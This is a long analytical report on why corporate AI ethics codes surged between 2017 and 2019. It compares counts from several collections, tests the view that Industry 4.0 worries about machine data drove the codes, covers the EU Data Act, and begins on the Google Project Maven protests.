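# Why corporate AI ethics codes peaked between 2017 and 2019

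## What AI ethics codes and Industry 4.0 were, and how many codes appeared each year

An AI ethics code is a published document in which an organisation states principles for developing or using artificial intelligence. Companies, governments, professional societies, universities and campaign groups have written them, under names such as "principles", "guidelines", "charter" or "framework". Very few existed before 2016. So many came out between 2017 and 2019 that *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024), a review of 200 such documents, describes an "AI ethics boom". Google, IBM, SAP, Sony and Deutsche Telekom published codes in those three years.

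There are four main explanations for the wave of corporate AI ethics codes. One links it to Industry 4.0, a programme begun in Germany to connect factory machines, sensors and software so that production runs on data, and to companies' worries about that data. The others are scandals and staff protests, a wish to hold off binding law, and imitation. Weighing these explanations requires knowing what rose, when, and by how much, but the numbers are uncertain.

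### What a code says and what stands behind it

Most codes list a handful of values with a brief explanation of each. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) coded 84 documents and found five themes in more than half of them: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The same word often had different meanings in different documents.

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, published a framework called ARCC in 2018. It calls for algorithms that people can understand and audit, for explanations of AI decisions "when appropriate", and for telling users a system's purpose and limits. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the text doesn't specify who must explain the decisions, or to whom. The phrase "when appropriate" also leaves room to give no explanation. IBM's *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for designers,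 calls for AI to "align with the norms and values of your user group in mind". This is narrower than a commitment to human values in general, because a user group can be small and select and may not include the people a system affects.

Some codes bind their issuer, while others only give advice. Jobin and colleagues found that 24 of their 84 documents were addressed to the issuer's own staff or members, while most of the others were addressed to several groups or to outsiders. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch built its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) around this difference. A "recommendation" makes demands on others, as when a charity lists what lawmakers should do. A "voluntary commitment" is a set of rules that an organisation agrees to follow without saying what happens if it breaks them. A "binding agreement" is a document whose issuer can punish a breach.

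For a company, those means may include an ethics board, a group inside or outside the company that advises on or reviews its AI projects. AlgorithmWatch accepts a corporate code as binding if people can complain to an ethics board or ombudsperson with at least the power to question the company's decision. This is a low bar, since the board may have no power to stop the decision. Even so, AlgorithmWatch found only a few guidelines in its inventory that mention any oversight or enforcement mechanism.

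Nearly all the codes are soft law, which Arizona State University's College of Law defines as substantive expectations that the government cannot directly enforce. Corrêa and colleagues classify 98% of their 200 documents as soft law. Self-regulation is narrower, covering only the rules that an industry or company writes for itself and applies to itself. Corrêa and colleagues put 24% of their documents in that class, while 56% only make recommendations and 20% propose state regulation.

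People often treat the two terms as synonyms, which matters for counting because governments write a great deal of soft law. Soft law can also be enforced without courts. The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* gives the example of leading medical journals, which publish stem cell research only from scientists who can show that they followed agreed standards. A company that writes its own code and polices it alone has no such outside enforcement.

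### Industry 4.0 and the "Fourth Industrial Revolution"

The term *Industrie 4.0* entered public use in Germany in April 2011, when Henning Kagermann, a former head of the software company SAP, Wolf-Dieter Lukas of the federal research ministry and Wolfgang Wahlster of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence set out the idea in an engineers' newspaper. It reached a large audience at the Hannover industrial fair that month, and the federal government added it to its high-technology strategy. A working group delivered detailed recommendations in 2013, and the trade associations for information technology, machine building and electrical engineering founded a joint platform to carry them out. Federal ministries took over leadership of the platform two years later.

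The "4.0" in Industry 4.0 refers to a fourth industrial revolution. Water and steam power drove the first, and electricity and the assembly line drove the second. The third began around 1970, when electronics and computers started to control machines. In the fourth, machines, workpieces and warehouses exchange data over networks and adjust production with little human intervention.

Sensors on a metal press in a car-parts factory might record vibration and temperature. Software compares the readings with those that preceded earlier breakdowns, predicts that a bearing will fail within days, orders a replacement and moves the next jobs to another press. "Industrial data" here means data like these, which come from machines, plants and the people who operate them, rather than the consumer shopping, browsing and location records that most public arguments about data concern. The data matter to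 the factory owner, the manufacturer of the press (who may read its sensors remotely), the software supplier, and the workers, whose pace the readings can reveal.

In English, the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" sounds like another name for Industry 4.0, but the term has a different origin. Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, made it the theme of the Forum's January 2016 meeting in Davos and the title of a book. He also counted this revolution as the fourth, but he extended the subject well beyond manufacturing to include gene editing, new materials, quantum computing and artificial intelligence, and their effects on jobs, governments and personal identity. Schwab was describing an era, while Industry 4.0 was a manufacturing programme backed by ministries, trade associations and technical standards.

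The difference affects what counts as evidence. A 2017 South Korean government plan, which Jobin and colleagues include among their 84 documents, has "Managing the Fourth Industrial Revolution" in its title, and its stated subject is the "intelligent information society" as a whole. A company that used Schwab's phrase in 2018 was using the vocabulary of Davos and was not necessarily referring to factory data. Industry 4.0 was about six years old when the wave of codes began, and Schwab's phrase was about one.

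### Main events, 2016 to 2020

The codes came out amid a run of scandals, national strategies and official guidelines. Corrêa and colleagues suggest several of the early scandals as possible causes of the boom. The AI Index (2021), a yearly data report from Stanford University, records many of the later steps.

- May 2016: The news organisation ProPublica reports racial bias in COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending.
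- September 2016: Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft found the Partnership on AI, which publishes its own tenets.
- January 2017: IBM publishes principles on transparency and trust, one of the first codes from a large company.
- March 2017: Canada launches the first national AI strategy.
- March 2018: The Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data breaks, and an Uber self-driving car kills a pedestrian.
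- June 2018: Google publishes its AI principles after staff protest against a military contract.
- April 2019: The European Commission's expert group publishes its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.
- May 2019: The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopts AI principles, and a Chinese coalition issues the Beijing AI Principles.
- February 2020: The European Commission publishes a white paper on AI.
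- June 2020: IBM leaves the facial-recognition business.
- December 2020: Google dismisses the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru.

### How many codes appeared each year

The most useful yearly figures come from the AI Ethics Lab in Boston, which kept a running collection of AI principles. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) charts them by year and type of issuer. The first two columns of figures in the table below come from that chart, and the other two are calculated from them.

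| Year | New documents | Private companies | All other issuers | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2 | not shown | not shown | 2 |
| 2016 | 2 | not shown | not shown | 4 |
| 2017 | 17 | 3 | 14 | 21 |
| 2018 | 45 | 19 | 26 | 66 |
| 2019 | 28 | 8 | 20 | 94 |
| 2020 | 23 | 15 | 8 | 117 |

The column for all documents shows almost none in 2015 and 2016, sharp increases in 2017 and 2018, and then a fall over the next two years. Of the 117 documents, 90 date from 2017 to 2019.

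Companies published few documents in 2017, when research and professional bodies wrote most of them. They then published 19 in 2018, 8 in 2019 and 15 in 2020. The AI Index calls 2018 "the clear high-water mark for tech companies", and it was also the top year for private companies in general, but their second-highest year was 2020, outside the 2017 to 2019 window. The total fell again between 2019 and 2020 because everyone else's output dropped from 20 documents to 8, while companies' output nearly doubled. Companies produced about two thirds of the new documents in 2020, up from less than a fifth in 2017.

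The yearly counts are small enough that chance could explain some of the differences between them. If codes arrive independently at a steady underlying rate, two yearly counts will typically differ by about the square root of their sum. Company codes rose by 16 from 2017 to 2018, against a typical chance difference of about 5, so chance is a very poor explanation for the rise. The fall of 11 from 2018 to 2019 is about twice the typical chance difference, so it is probably real. The counts for 2018 and 2020 differ by only 4, where chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 6. That is too little to conclude with confidence that companies were more active in 2018 than in 2020. If companies were copying one another, the codes were not independent and the counts would vary more by chance, which makes even the 2019 fall less certain.

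Corrêa and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in a larger sample of 200 documents. Of these, 129 date from 2017 to 2019, with 61 from 2018 and an average of 34 from each of the other two years. Private companies produced 24% of the sample, or about 48 documents, the same share as governments. Half of the company documents come from North America. IBM produced five and Microsoft four, more than almost any other institution.

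The count by Jobin and colleagues is the oldest of the three. They found that 88% of their 84 documents came out after 2016. Of the 84, private companies wrote 19, alliances of companies wrote 4, and government agencies wrote 18. At most 16 companies wrote the 19 company documents, because IBM, Intel and Microsoft each appear twice. They include telephone operators, software firms, consultancies, a Finnish bank and a maker of video game software.

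A fourth count, by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, appears in the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019). PwC screened 110 documents and kept 59 that set out principles. Technology companies wrote 11 of these, and a mixed group of industry and consultancy bodies wrote 8. Associations and consortiums published first, and the other kinds of issuer followed in 2018 and 2019. The AI Ethics Lab's figures also show that companies began publishing principles after other bodies had.

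### How researchers made the collections, and what weakens them

No register of AI ethics codes exists, so each team had to go looking, and each method of looking favours some documents over others.

Jobin and colleagues began with four web pages that listed AI principles. These led to 68 sources, of which 30 met their criteria and 27 remained after they removed duplicates. Google searches added 28 more, and following references between documents added 17. While analysing the material, they kept looking for new releases until 23 April 2019 and found another 12, which suggests that codes were still appearing quickly in early 2019. Because the study ends inside the supposed peak, it can show a steep rise but not a fall.

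The same problem is worse in the largest collection, for which researchers at Arizona State University gathered 634 soft law programmes on AI from 2001 to 2019. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports that about 90% of them date from 2017 to 2019, and *Soft law 2.0*, which describes the same database, reports that only 20 date from the first fourteen years. The 90% figure is evidence of a surge but not of a peak, because the collection stops in 2019 and would look the same if the number of new programmes had doubled in 2020.

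The share of documents dated 2017 to 2019 is smaller in collections that end later. It is about 90% in the Arizona collection, which ends in 2019, 77% in the AI Ethics Lab's, which ends in 2020, and 64.5% in the sample of Corrêa and colleagues, which includes documents from as late as 2022. The collections differ in other ways too, but adding later years is bound to lower the share somewhat. The share of documents in a chosen window is therefore a poor measure of a peak, and yearly counts are much better.

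Even yearly counts favour older codes, which have had more time to appear in the lists and footnotes that some teams use to find them. The AI Ethics Lab's team was also small. *Toolbox* (2020) credits four people with the lab's data collection. The AI Index chart dates the lab's data to 2020, so the figures for that year may not run to December. If they do not, the 15 company codes counted for 2020 are a minimum, and the gap between 2018 and 2020 shrinks or disappears.

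The collections of codes also draw on one another. Corrêa and colleagues started with two existing repositories, the AlgorithmWatch inventory with 167 documents and Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles with 90, then removed duplicates and searched the web for more. The two lists hold 257 entries and the final sample only 200, so at least 57 entries were duplicates or dropped out for other reasons. AlgorithmWatch launched its inventory in 2019, and the other project published its method in late 2018, so both sources took shape around the years in which the boom appears. Collections that share these sources repeat the documents that were famous in 2019 and may all miss obscure ones from 2021. Agreement between collections is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

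Language also limits which codes the studies counted. Jobin and colleagues accepted texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and warn that their search may have favoured English ones. Corrêa and colleagues could read English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. Only 11 of their 200 documents come from China and one from India, but they reject the conclusion that nobody there was discussing AI ethics. A code that a Chinese or Japanese company published only in its own language had little chance of being included in either study. The yearly figures therefore describe a wave of codes in English and a few other European languages.

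The totals also depend on what counts as a code. PwC excluded 51 of its 110 documents because they were reviews or recommendations without a set of principles. Corrêa and colleagues include policy frameworks, practical guides and software tools. The Arizona database is broader still. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, one of its makers, said in the Carnegie Council's *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021) that "40-something percent" of the database's programmes came from government institutions, so the total of 634 is not a count of corporate promises.

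Dates are also unreliable, because companies publish codes as web pages and revise them. Jobin and colleagues' reference list dates both SAP's guiding principles and IBM's *Everyday Ethics* to 2018, while Corrêa and colleagues' list dates them to 2021 and 2019 respectively. With yearly company counts of 19, 8 and 15, a few such differences would be enough to flatten or sharpen the peak. One version of the AI Index report for 2021 is also inconsistent, giving the number of documents from Europe and Central Asia as 52 in the text and 44 in a box on the same page.

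### Flow, stock and what holds for companies

Some of the disagreement about the peak comes from confusing the number of new codes each year with the total number in existence. In the AI Ethics Lab's figures, the number of new codes fell by 38% in 2019, from 45 to 28, while the total grew by 42%, from 66 to 94. In 2020 the number of new codes fell again and the total grew by about a quarter. The total in existence can only fall if organisations withdraw codes, which a running total of publications would not show.

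This may explain why AlgorithmWatch, which knew the material well, wrote of an "increase in the number of guidelines in 2019 and 2020", just when the AI Ethics Lab's yearly figures start to fall. The two sources agree if AlgorithmWatch meant the total number of guidelines in existence. Its inventory is also dated April 2020, so it could have covered only the first months of that year. AlgorithmWatch may also have been describing the growth of its own list, which began in 2019 and expanded as outsiders submitted documents, including old ones. The statement gives no yearly numbers, so it cannot overturn the AI Ethics Lab's count, but it does leave some doubt about the 2019 downturn. The inventory cannot settle the long-run trend either, because AlgorithmWatch stopped accepting submissions in 2024.

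The evidence for a peak is good when documents of all kinds are counted. Two collections that extend past 2019 both show far more new codes in 2018 than in an average year before or after, and no known bias in the searches would produce the steep climb to that year. The evidence for companies alone is weaker. Corporate codes were rare until 2017 and became common in 2018, a large jump that fits the order in which PwC found that different kinds of issuer began publishing codes. The company figures after 2018 come from one small collection and show a dip and a partial recovery rather than a sustained decline. It is accurate to say that corporate codes peaked between 2017 and 2019 if this means that the highest year on record falls in that period, but output was uneven during those years and did not stop afterward.

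Most companies that used AI never published an ethics code. The AI Ethics Lab found 45 company documents from 2017 to 2020, and Corrêa and colleagues found about 48 in their whole sample. In a 2020 McKinsey survey reported by the AI Index, more than half of 2,395 respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one part of its business. Companies with codes would still be a minority if the collections had missed several codes for every one they found. This report therefore needs to explain the motives of a few dozen companies, mostly large and well known, that wrote most of their codes within about three years.

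## The view that companies were answering worries about industrial data

This view comes from Tan and Hoffmann (2026), two researchers at ABB, a Swiss-Swedish maker of robots, drives and control systems. In *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, they write that most AI ethics guidelines came out between 2017 and 2019, at the peak of Industry 4.0. They say businesses published the guidelines to counter the common criticism that companies collected too much data and used it for unethical purposes.

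Tan and Hoffmann say the companies had three aims. The companies wanted their customers, who in this sector are mostly other companies, to trust new systems that run on data and AI. They also wanted society to see them as trustworthy, and they wanted to keep governments and international bodies from passing laws that the companies considered unnecessary. The last two aims would appeal to a search engine company as much as to a maker of turbines. This explanation differs from others in its focus on industrial customers and the data their machines produce.

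It isn't clear which guidelines Tan and Hoffmann mean. They make the claim just after describing AlgorithmWatch's inventory, which covers governments, professional bodies and internet companies as well as manufacturers. The claim is implausible as a statement about all of them, because a government ministry or a Finnish bank didn't need to reassure factory owners about sensor readings. Since the rest of the chapter is about industrial companies, the fairer reading is that they mean those companies' guidelines, and the claim is quite plausible when limited to them.

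### Why machine data caused worry

Machine builders have a sound technical reason to want data from their customers' factories. A bearing in a well-made press might fail once in several years, so a single factory will rarely record enough breakdowns for software to learn the warning signs. The maker can learn them by combining readings from hundreds of presses. In a talk on monitoring, ABB (2015) called it essential to combine data from many installations of the same type of device across the industry. But Tan and Hoffmann point out that engineers adapt each machine to its own job, so the maker can't directly combine readings from two machines of the same type. It therefore needs to know something about how each customer uses its machine, which the customer may want to keep private.

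According to Tan and Hoffmann, industrial data contain information about suppliers, products, production know-how, finances and people. A factory may have spent years finding the right combination of speed, pressure and temperature for a difficult part. If the machine records all three, anyone with the readings and some expertise can reconstruct much of that work. Customers have some power because they can refuse to connect the machine. They also buy from the same suppliers for decades, so a supplier that loses their trust could lose many years of sales.

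European law didn't settle who controlled the data. Ownership generally applies to physical things, and a temperature reading isn't one. Copyright protects creative works, and data protection law covers information about identifiable people. Trade secret law protects information a company keeps secret, but the factory and the machine builder could each regard the same readings as their own secret. *Internet of Things* (2017), a legal study of rights to data in Europe, found no clear property right in data from connected devices. In practice, whoever had technical access controlled the data, within any limits the contract set.

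German industry was working on these legal questions before the wave of AI ethics codes began. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, published *Rechtliche Aspekte von Industrie 4.0* (2016), a guide to the legal side of Industry 4.0, in April. BMWi, the federal economics ministry, followed in October with *Industrie 4.0* (2016), a brochure on how the law was keeping pace.

Tan and Hoffmann report that workers and their elected representatives, the works councils, feared surveillance, loss of privacy and replacement by machines. In Germany, works councils have a say over any technical device that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and an employer that can't reach agreement with its council has to go through a conciliation board. A supplier's software could therefore go unused even if a factory's managers wanted it.

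### Who sees what on one connected press

Suppose the metal press in the car-parts factory sends its maker data on vibration and temperature, along with a record of each stroke, the force used and the login of the operator on duty.

The maker can learn a lot from the stroke count alone. At 15 strokes a minute for 16 hours a day, the press turns out 14,400 parts. If the count drops to 9,000 and stays there, the maker can infer that the factory has lost more than a third of the work on that press, perhaps before the factory's bank finds out. Thicker or stronger metal takes more force to shape, so an expert could use the force readings to estimate what material the factory is pressing and how it has set up its tools.

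Know-how can also leak without anyone stealing a file. Suppose the factory discovers that slowing the last part of each stroke halves its scrap. The maker finds the same pattern in the pooled data and recommends the slower stroke to all its customers, including the factory's competitors. The other customers benefit, but the factory loses the advantage its discovery gave it.

| Party | What it can see | What it fears |
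|---|---|---|
| Factory owner | Whatever the maker's software displays | That the maker learns its output and methods, and that rivals benefit |
| Press maker | Readings from this press and from other customers' presses | That customers refuse to connect, or that competitors copy its analysis |
| Cloud company | Data that it stores for the maker, usually encrypted | Blame for a leak or an outage |
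| Independent repair firm | Nothing, unless the owner or the maker passes readings on | Losing its maintenance work to the maker |
| Operators and works council | Often only what the employer shows them | A record of each person's pace and pauses, and job losses |

No single promise would address the worries of everyone in the table. If the maker removes the operators' names, the operators are protected from the maker, but the factory's secrets are still exposed. If the maker promises the factory full control of the data, the factory's managers can still use the login records to compare operators. The independent repair firm wants the readings shared more freely, while the factory owner mostly wants the opposite. A document responding to worries about industrial data would therefore have to cover production secrets, access and contracts as well as privacy.

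### What industry published about machine data

Documents of this kind exist and are the best evidence for Tan and Hoffmann's view. The earliest comes from ZVEI, the association of the German electrical industry. *Digitalen Wandel gestalten, Vertrauen schaffen* ("shaping digital change, creating trust"), dated 11 November 2015, is version 1.0 of the association's guidelines on the responsible handling of data. ZVEI acknowledges that the collection and analysis of data worries many people, and says that its member companies take those worries seriously. It points out that new industrial business models depend on exchanging sensitive data about companies' own know-how, and it calls trust the precondition for that exchange. It also offers to discuss new uses of data with politicians and trade unions.

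ZVEI also rejected any monopoly over technical data and argued that companies should be able to share data without first handing over everything for someone else to analyse. Otherwise, it warned, customer relationships would run through a few channels and new firms would struggle to enter the market. It was worried that powerful data platforms might come between German machine builders and their customers.

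Deutsche Telekom, the German telecommunications company, followed in January 2016 with six data privacy principles written specifically for the "Internet of Things" and Industry 4.0. Its data privacy officer, Claus-Dieter Ulmer, said that digitisation could succeed only if people had confidence in it, and that the company wanted to increase acceptance of new business models. This is very close to the customer trust that Tan and Hoffmann describe. Despite their title, the principles mostly protect individuals, apart from a call for clear responsibilities when several companies process data together. They offer no comparable protection for a factory's production secrets. Deutsche Telekom promises to anonymise or pseudonymise data, to obtain consent before linking the data back to a person, and to pass on nothing that would let others draw conclusions about individuals.

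ABB's own contribution fits the explanation best. In March 2017 it launched ABB Ability, a range of digital services for factories, utilities and transport. Robotics & Automation News (2017) quotes ABB's then chief executive, Ulrich Spiesshofer, citing an installed base of more than 70 million connected devices. A month later ABB publicised a "data manifesto" for customers of such services. It promised that it would not own customers' data, that they would always know what it did with the data, and that it would share nothing without their explicit consent. The promise covered machine data as well as personal data. ABB also describes the manifesto as a call for the whole industry, including competitors, to state what data they collect, why they need it, and what happens to it when a customer leaves.

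ABB, one of the largest companies in the sector, published a manifesto answering the worries a factory owner would have, just as it began selling a new data service. Tan and Hoffmann, who work for ABB, mention manifestos on the handling of industrial data among the companies' initiatives. Their account may accurately describe what happened at ABB.

ZVEI issued a much longer second version, *Guidelines of the electrical industry for the responsible use of data*, in January 2020. Its ten guidelines cover subjects including personal data, access, security, the transfer of data between systems, and fair competition between platforms. On access, ZVEI holds that each generator of data should in principle be able to decide what happens to it. ZVEI opposes any new legal right to own data and wants partners to settle access in fair contracts.

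The wording leaves the main dispute open. The factory runs the press and the maker built its sensors, so both could claim to be the generator of the data. Settling this by contract favours the side with more bargaining power, and a small factory will often have to accept a large supplier's terms. Another of the ten guidelines treats the value companies gain by analysing data as an asset that deserves protection. ZVEI's example is Siemens, which holds patents on methods for using data from a fleet of machines to decide when to service them. The guidelines respond to customers' worries, but they also protect the interests of the companies that analyse the data.

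None of these four documents is an AI ethics code in the usual sense. The ten guidelines of 2020 mention AI once, as an example of a way to evaluate data, and the other three documents deal with data and privacy in general.

### The AI codes of Deutsche Telekom, SAP, Bosch and Merck KGaA

Deutsche Telekom published principles for both Industry 4.0 and AI, so the two can be compared. It presented its nine AI guidelines in May 2018, a little over two years after the Industry 4.0 principles, and named different concerns: that AI might adopt human prejudices, that people might not realise they were talking to a bot, and that nobody could tell how a "black box" had reached its result. The company's chief compliance officer, Manuela Mackert, had asked the units that used or developed AI to draw up the policy. They also held discussions with outside organisations, including Google, Microsoft and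 the Partnership on AI. The guidelines require a named person to be responsible for every AI system, and they commit the company to telling customers what types of their data it uses. The company's account of how the guidelines came about doesn't mention machine data or factories.

SAP is a good candidate for an industrial motive, since many manufacturers run their business on its software and a former head of the company helped to launch Industry 4.0. It published seven guiding principles on 18 September 2018, alongside an external advisory panel. Saudi Gazette's *SAP issues ethics code for artificial intelligence* (2018) reported that the company wanted to prevent AI from infringing people's rights, displacing workers or inheriting its designers' biases. Only the sixth principle is devoted to data. In it, SAP promises to communicate clearly how, why, where and when its AI software uses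 customer data and anonymised user data. That would reassure a factory owner, but SAP frames it as a matter of data protection and privacy. SAP describes the principles as a commitment to go beyond what the law requires.

Bosch makes car parts, tools, household appliances and factory equipment, and sells Industry 4.0 technology to other manufacturers. It announced its *AI code of ethics* on 19 February 2020 at its annual conference on the Internet of Things, where a statement about machine data would have fit. Yet none of the code's five guidelines deals with collecting data. They concern the company's values, human control over decisions that affect people, safe and explainable products, trust, and compliance with law and ethical principles. Volkmar Denner, then chief executive, said the goal was for people to trust Bosch's AI-based products. The company also noted that it was acting well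 before binding EU standards arrived. Both statements fit the aims Tan and Hoffmann describe, but neither addresses the criticism that companies collect too much data.

The *Code of Digital Ethics* (2021) of Merck KGaA, the German pharmaceutical and chemicals company, does address that criticism. It commits the company to collecting only the data that a project needs. The reasoning is that someone may later use the data for purposes nobody foresaw, so unnecessary collection raises the risk of misuse. This is the most direct answer to the charge of excessive collection in the four companies' codes.

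In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Merck Digital Ethics Advisory Panel tackles tech questions* (2021), Manfred Klevesath, Merck KGaA's head of bioethics and digital ethics, traces the company's digital ethics panel to Syntropy, a partnership with the US data company Palantir that combines health data for research. Merck KGaA first took the plans to its existing bioethics panel, but that panel lacked the expertise for questions about digital health records and similar matters, so the company set up a separate group. The new group's first task was to develop the company's digital ethics code, which took effect in May 2021, well after the supposed peak.

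In *A Code of Digital Ethics*, Becker, Nemat and colleagues (2022) give an unusually full account of how Merck KGaA wrote its code. The six writers were all involved in the project, and three were company employees. They explain that the law had not kept up with digital technology, so a company that wanted to act responsibly had to find its own standards. They also hoped the code would build trust with customers and business partners. Merck KGaA therefore shared this motive with Tan and Hoffmann's industrial companies, even though its data came from patients.

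### How well the explanation fits the evidence

Tan and Hoffmann cite no evidence of why companies wrote the guidelines, such as interviews, internal documents or surveys. The published analyses they refer to describe what the guidelines contain. They state that their findings rest on their experience in research and development and are not necessarily ABB's views. Such experience is useful, especially on what customers complained about, but it is less reliable on what executives intended and may give ABB's circumstances too much weight. People who work for industrial companies may also find it easier to remember codes as a sensible response to criticism than as an attempt to avoid regulation, though Tan and Hoffmann do list preventing regulation among the aims and warn of "ethics-washing".

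They write that industrial companies mostly avoided the word "ethics" when describing their research and development. They suggest that people saw ethics as opposed to business goals, that companies may not have realised the term covered their work, and that separate departments for legal affairs, integrity and sustainability handled such questions. Those departments were also responsible for the AI ethics guidelines. If so, engineers like Tan and Hoffmann were not closely involved in writing the codes, which weakens their account.

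Avoiding the word also affects the counts of codes, because researchers who search for AI ethics principles will easily miss a "data manifesto" or an association's guidelines on data and platforms. The documents that best fit the explanation are therefore among the least likely to have contributed to the peak in the yearly figures. Even if Tan and Hoffmann are right about why industrial companies wrote such documents, they may not have explained why so many AI ethics codes appeared in 2018.

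The dates also fit this view poorly. ZVEI published its guidelines in 2015 and 2020, on either side of the supposed peak. Deutsche Telekom's principles for Industry 4.0 date from 2016, and ABB's manifesto from early 2017, when companies had hardly begun to publish AI principles. Manufacturers published their AI codes late. Bosch's appeared in February 2020 and Merck KGaA's in 2021. The carmaker BMW Group (2020) published seven principles in October 2020, building on the EU's requirements for trustworthy AI. The German companies that published AI codes in 2018, Deutsche Telekom and SAP, sell telecommunications and software. These are only a handful of cases, and another manufacturer may well have published a code in 2018. But if worries about factory data had driven the wave of AI codes, manufacturers should have been among the first to publish them.

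It is also doubtful that Industry 4.0 peaked between 2017 and 2019. Tan and Hoffmann offer no measure of the peak. Mentions of "big data" on companies' earnings calls with investors, a rough measure from the AI Index, peaked in 2017. That suggests excitement about collecting data was high as the wave of codes began. But "big data" is a broader term, which retailers and banks used as readily as manufacturers, and companies can talk less about a technology while still working on it. A German working group completed the fourth version of the country's standardisation roadmap for Industry 4.0 in 2020, and DIN (2022), the national standards body, published a progress report on it in April 2022. Public excitement may have peaked between 2017 and 2019, but the programme continued well beyond those years. Even a clear peak in 2018 would be weak evidence that worries about industrial data prompted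 the codes, because scandals, staff protests and plans for regulation came in the same period.

The contents of the codes are a better test. If companies mainly wanted to answer the charge of collecting too much data, most codes should at least discuss data collection. Becker and colleagues examined 42 European guidelines on data and algorithms from 2015 to 2019 and counted how many mentioned each topic. Transparency appeared in 39, bias in 24, data protection in 21 and data collection in only 16, or fewer than two in five. The sample includes guidelines from governments and other public bodies, so the share among companies could be higher. But it also includes guidelines specifically about data, which should raise the figure for data collection.

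The complaint about "too much" data also fits consumer services better than factories. Tan and Hoffmann describe industrial data pools as smaller than those of consumer companies and often sparse in information, and they would like industry to share more data where its business interests allow. A factory owner may object to a supplier collecting even a little data, but that objection is about who learns what rather than how much is collected. A search engine or social network that gathers records on hundreds of millions of people is easier to accuse of collecting too much. Tan and Hoffmann may have applied a criticism of consumer companies to their own sector.

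Another objection to this view is that a factory needs enforceable terms and technical barriers to protect its secrets, and a public list of values provides neither. Suppliers seem to have understood this. ZVEI's 2020 guidelines describe contract terms from Siemens that give customers of its industrial platform control over personal data and the right to audit how Siemens handles that data. They also describe a platform from the lighting company Osram that keeps customers' data strictly separate, and whose operator does not use the data for its own purposes. A public statement can still help to open a negotiation, and ZVEI describes ABB's manifesto as a starting point for discussions about new digital products.

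Worries about industrial data are a good explanation for a small group of documents on data, most of them from 2015 to 2017. They probably also made some AI codes easier to write, because a company that had already promised to handle machine data responsibly had staff, committees and wording it could use again for AI. Deutsche Telekom may be an example. But these worries don't adequately explain the jump in corporate AI codes in 2018. In their own accounts from that year, companies mention bias, bots, jobs and black boxes, but hardly mention industrial machines.

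### How the EU Data Act dealt with machine data

The dispute over machine data eventually led to the EU's Data Act, which came into force in January 2024 and has applied since September 2025. It covers connected products, from cars to factory machines, and the digital services that go with them. It creates no general right to own data, which is what ZVEI had asked for in 2020. Instead, it gives rights to users, meaning the people or companies that own, rent or lease the product.

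In the press example, the factory is the user. It can obtain the readings free of charge and can require the maker to pass them on to an independent repair firm. The maker needs a contract with the factory to use data that don't concern individuals. It may not use them to work out the factory's finances or production methods in a way that could harm the factory's market position, so it can no longer use the stroke count to infer that the factory has lost orders.

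In return, the maker can insist on confidentiality measures for its trade secrets and, in exceptional cases, refuse to share them. Neither the factory nor the repair firm may use the data to develop a competing press. Companies still settle much of the detail by contract, as ZVEI wanted, but an unfair term imposed on a take-it-or-leave-it basis does not bind the weaker company. The operators gain least from the new rules, since their login records are still a matter for data protection law and their works council.

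Tan and Hoffmann believe that industrial companies hoped voluntary principles would prevent legislation. If so, the companies failed in the area closest to their own business. In 2017, ABB voluntarily promised its customers openness about their data. Customers now have legal rights to access and share the data that ABB's connected electrical products generate, and ABB has a web page with information about these data and helps customers exercise those rights.

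## The view that companies were answering scandals and staff protests

In the spring of 2018, the public was angry with technology companies. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) lists some of the reasons: false stories on social media during the 2016 US election, Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, Google's work for the military, Palantir's software for deporting migrants, and racial bias in software used by criminal courts. The result was a "techlash", a growing public hostility towards the largest technology companies. Many people in the industry and in universities blamed the harms on engineers' lack of ethical training and principles. Companies, universities and governments then began to provide ethics training and principles.

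The techlash and the largest number of new codes both came in 2018, which fits this explanation well, but many other things happened that year. Google's case is a better test because journalists followed its staff's protest almost week by week until the company published its principles.

### Project Maven and the revolt at Google

The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software that could recognise up to 38 categories of objects, including vehicles, and track people as they came and went. Google won a contract that September. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had tried to conceal its role by working through another contractor. Google executives described the contract as worth $9 million, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

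Many Google employees first heard of the contract in late February 2018. Conger and Cameron made it public in March, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. A Google spokesperson told them that the company was supplying open-source software for "non-offensive" uses, and that people would review the images the software flagged. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons.

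By early April more than 3,000 employees had signed an open letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. South Asia Citizens Wire's *Our employer shouldn’t be in the business of war* (2018) reproduces the letter. The employees asked him to cancel Maven immediately and to "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They found Greene's assurances too narrow, because the military could easily use the software to help with both tasks once Google had delivered it. They also warned that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to hire.

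The second demand is strong evidence for this explanation, because staff were asking for a published policy as well as an end to the contract. *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018) reports that, about a week later, Greene told a staff meeting that Google was drafting ethical principles. She promised that Google would take on no more work like Maven until it had them, and she regretted that it had signed the Maven contract without them.

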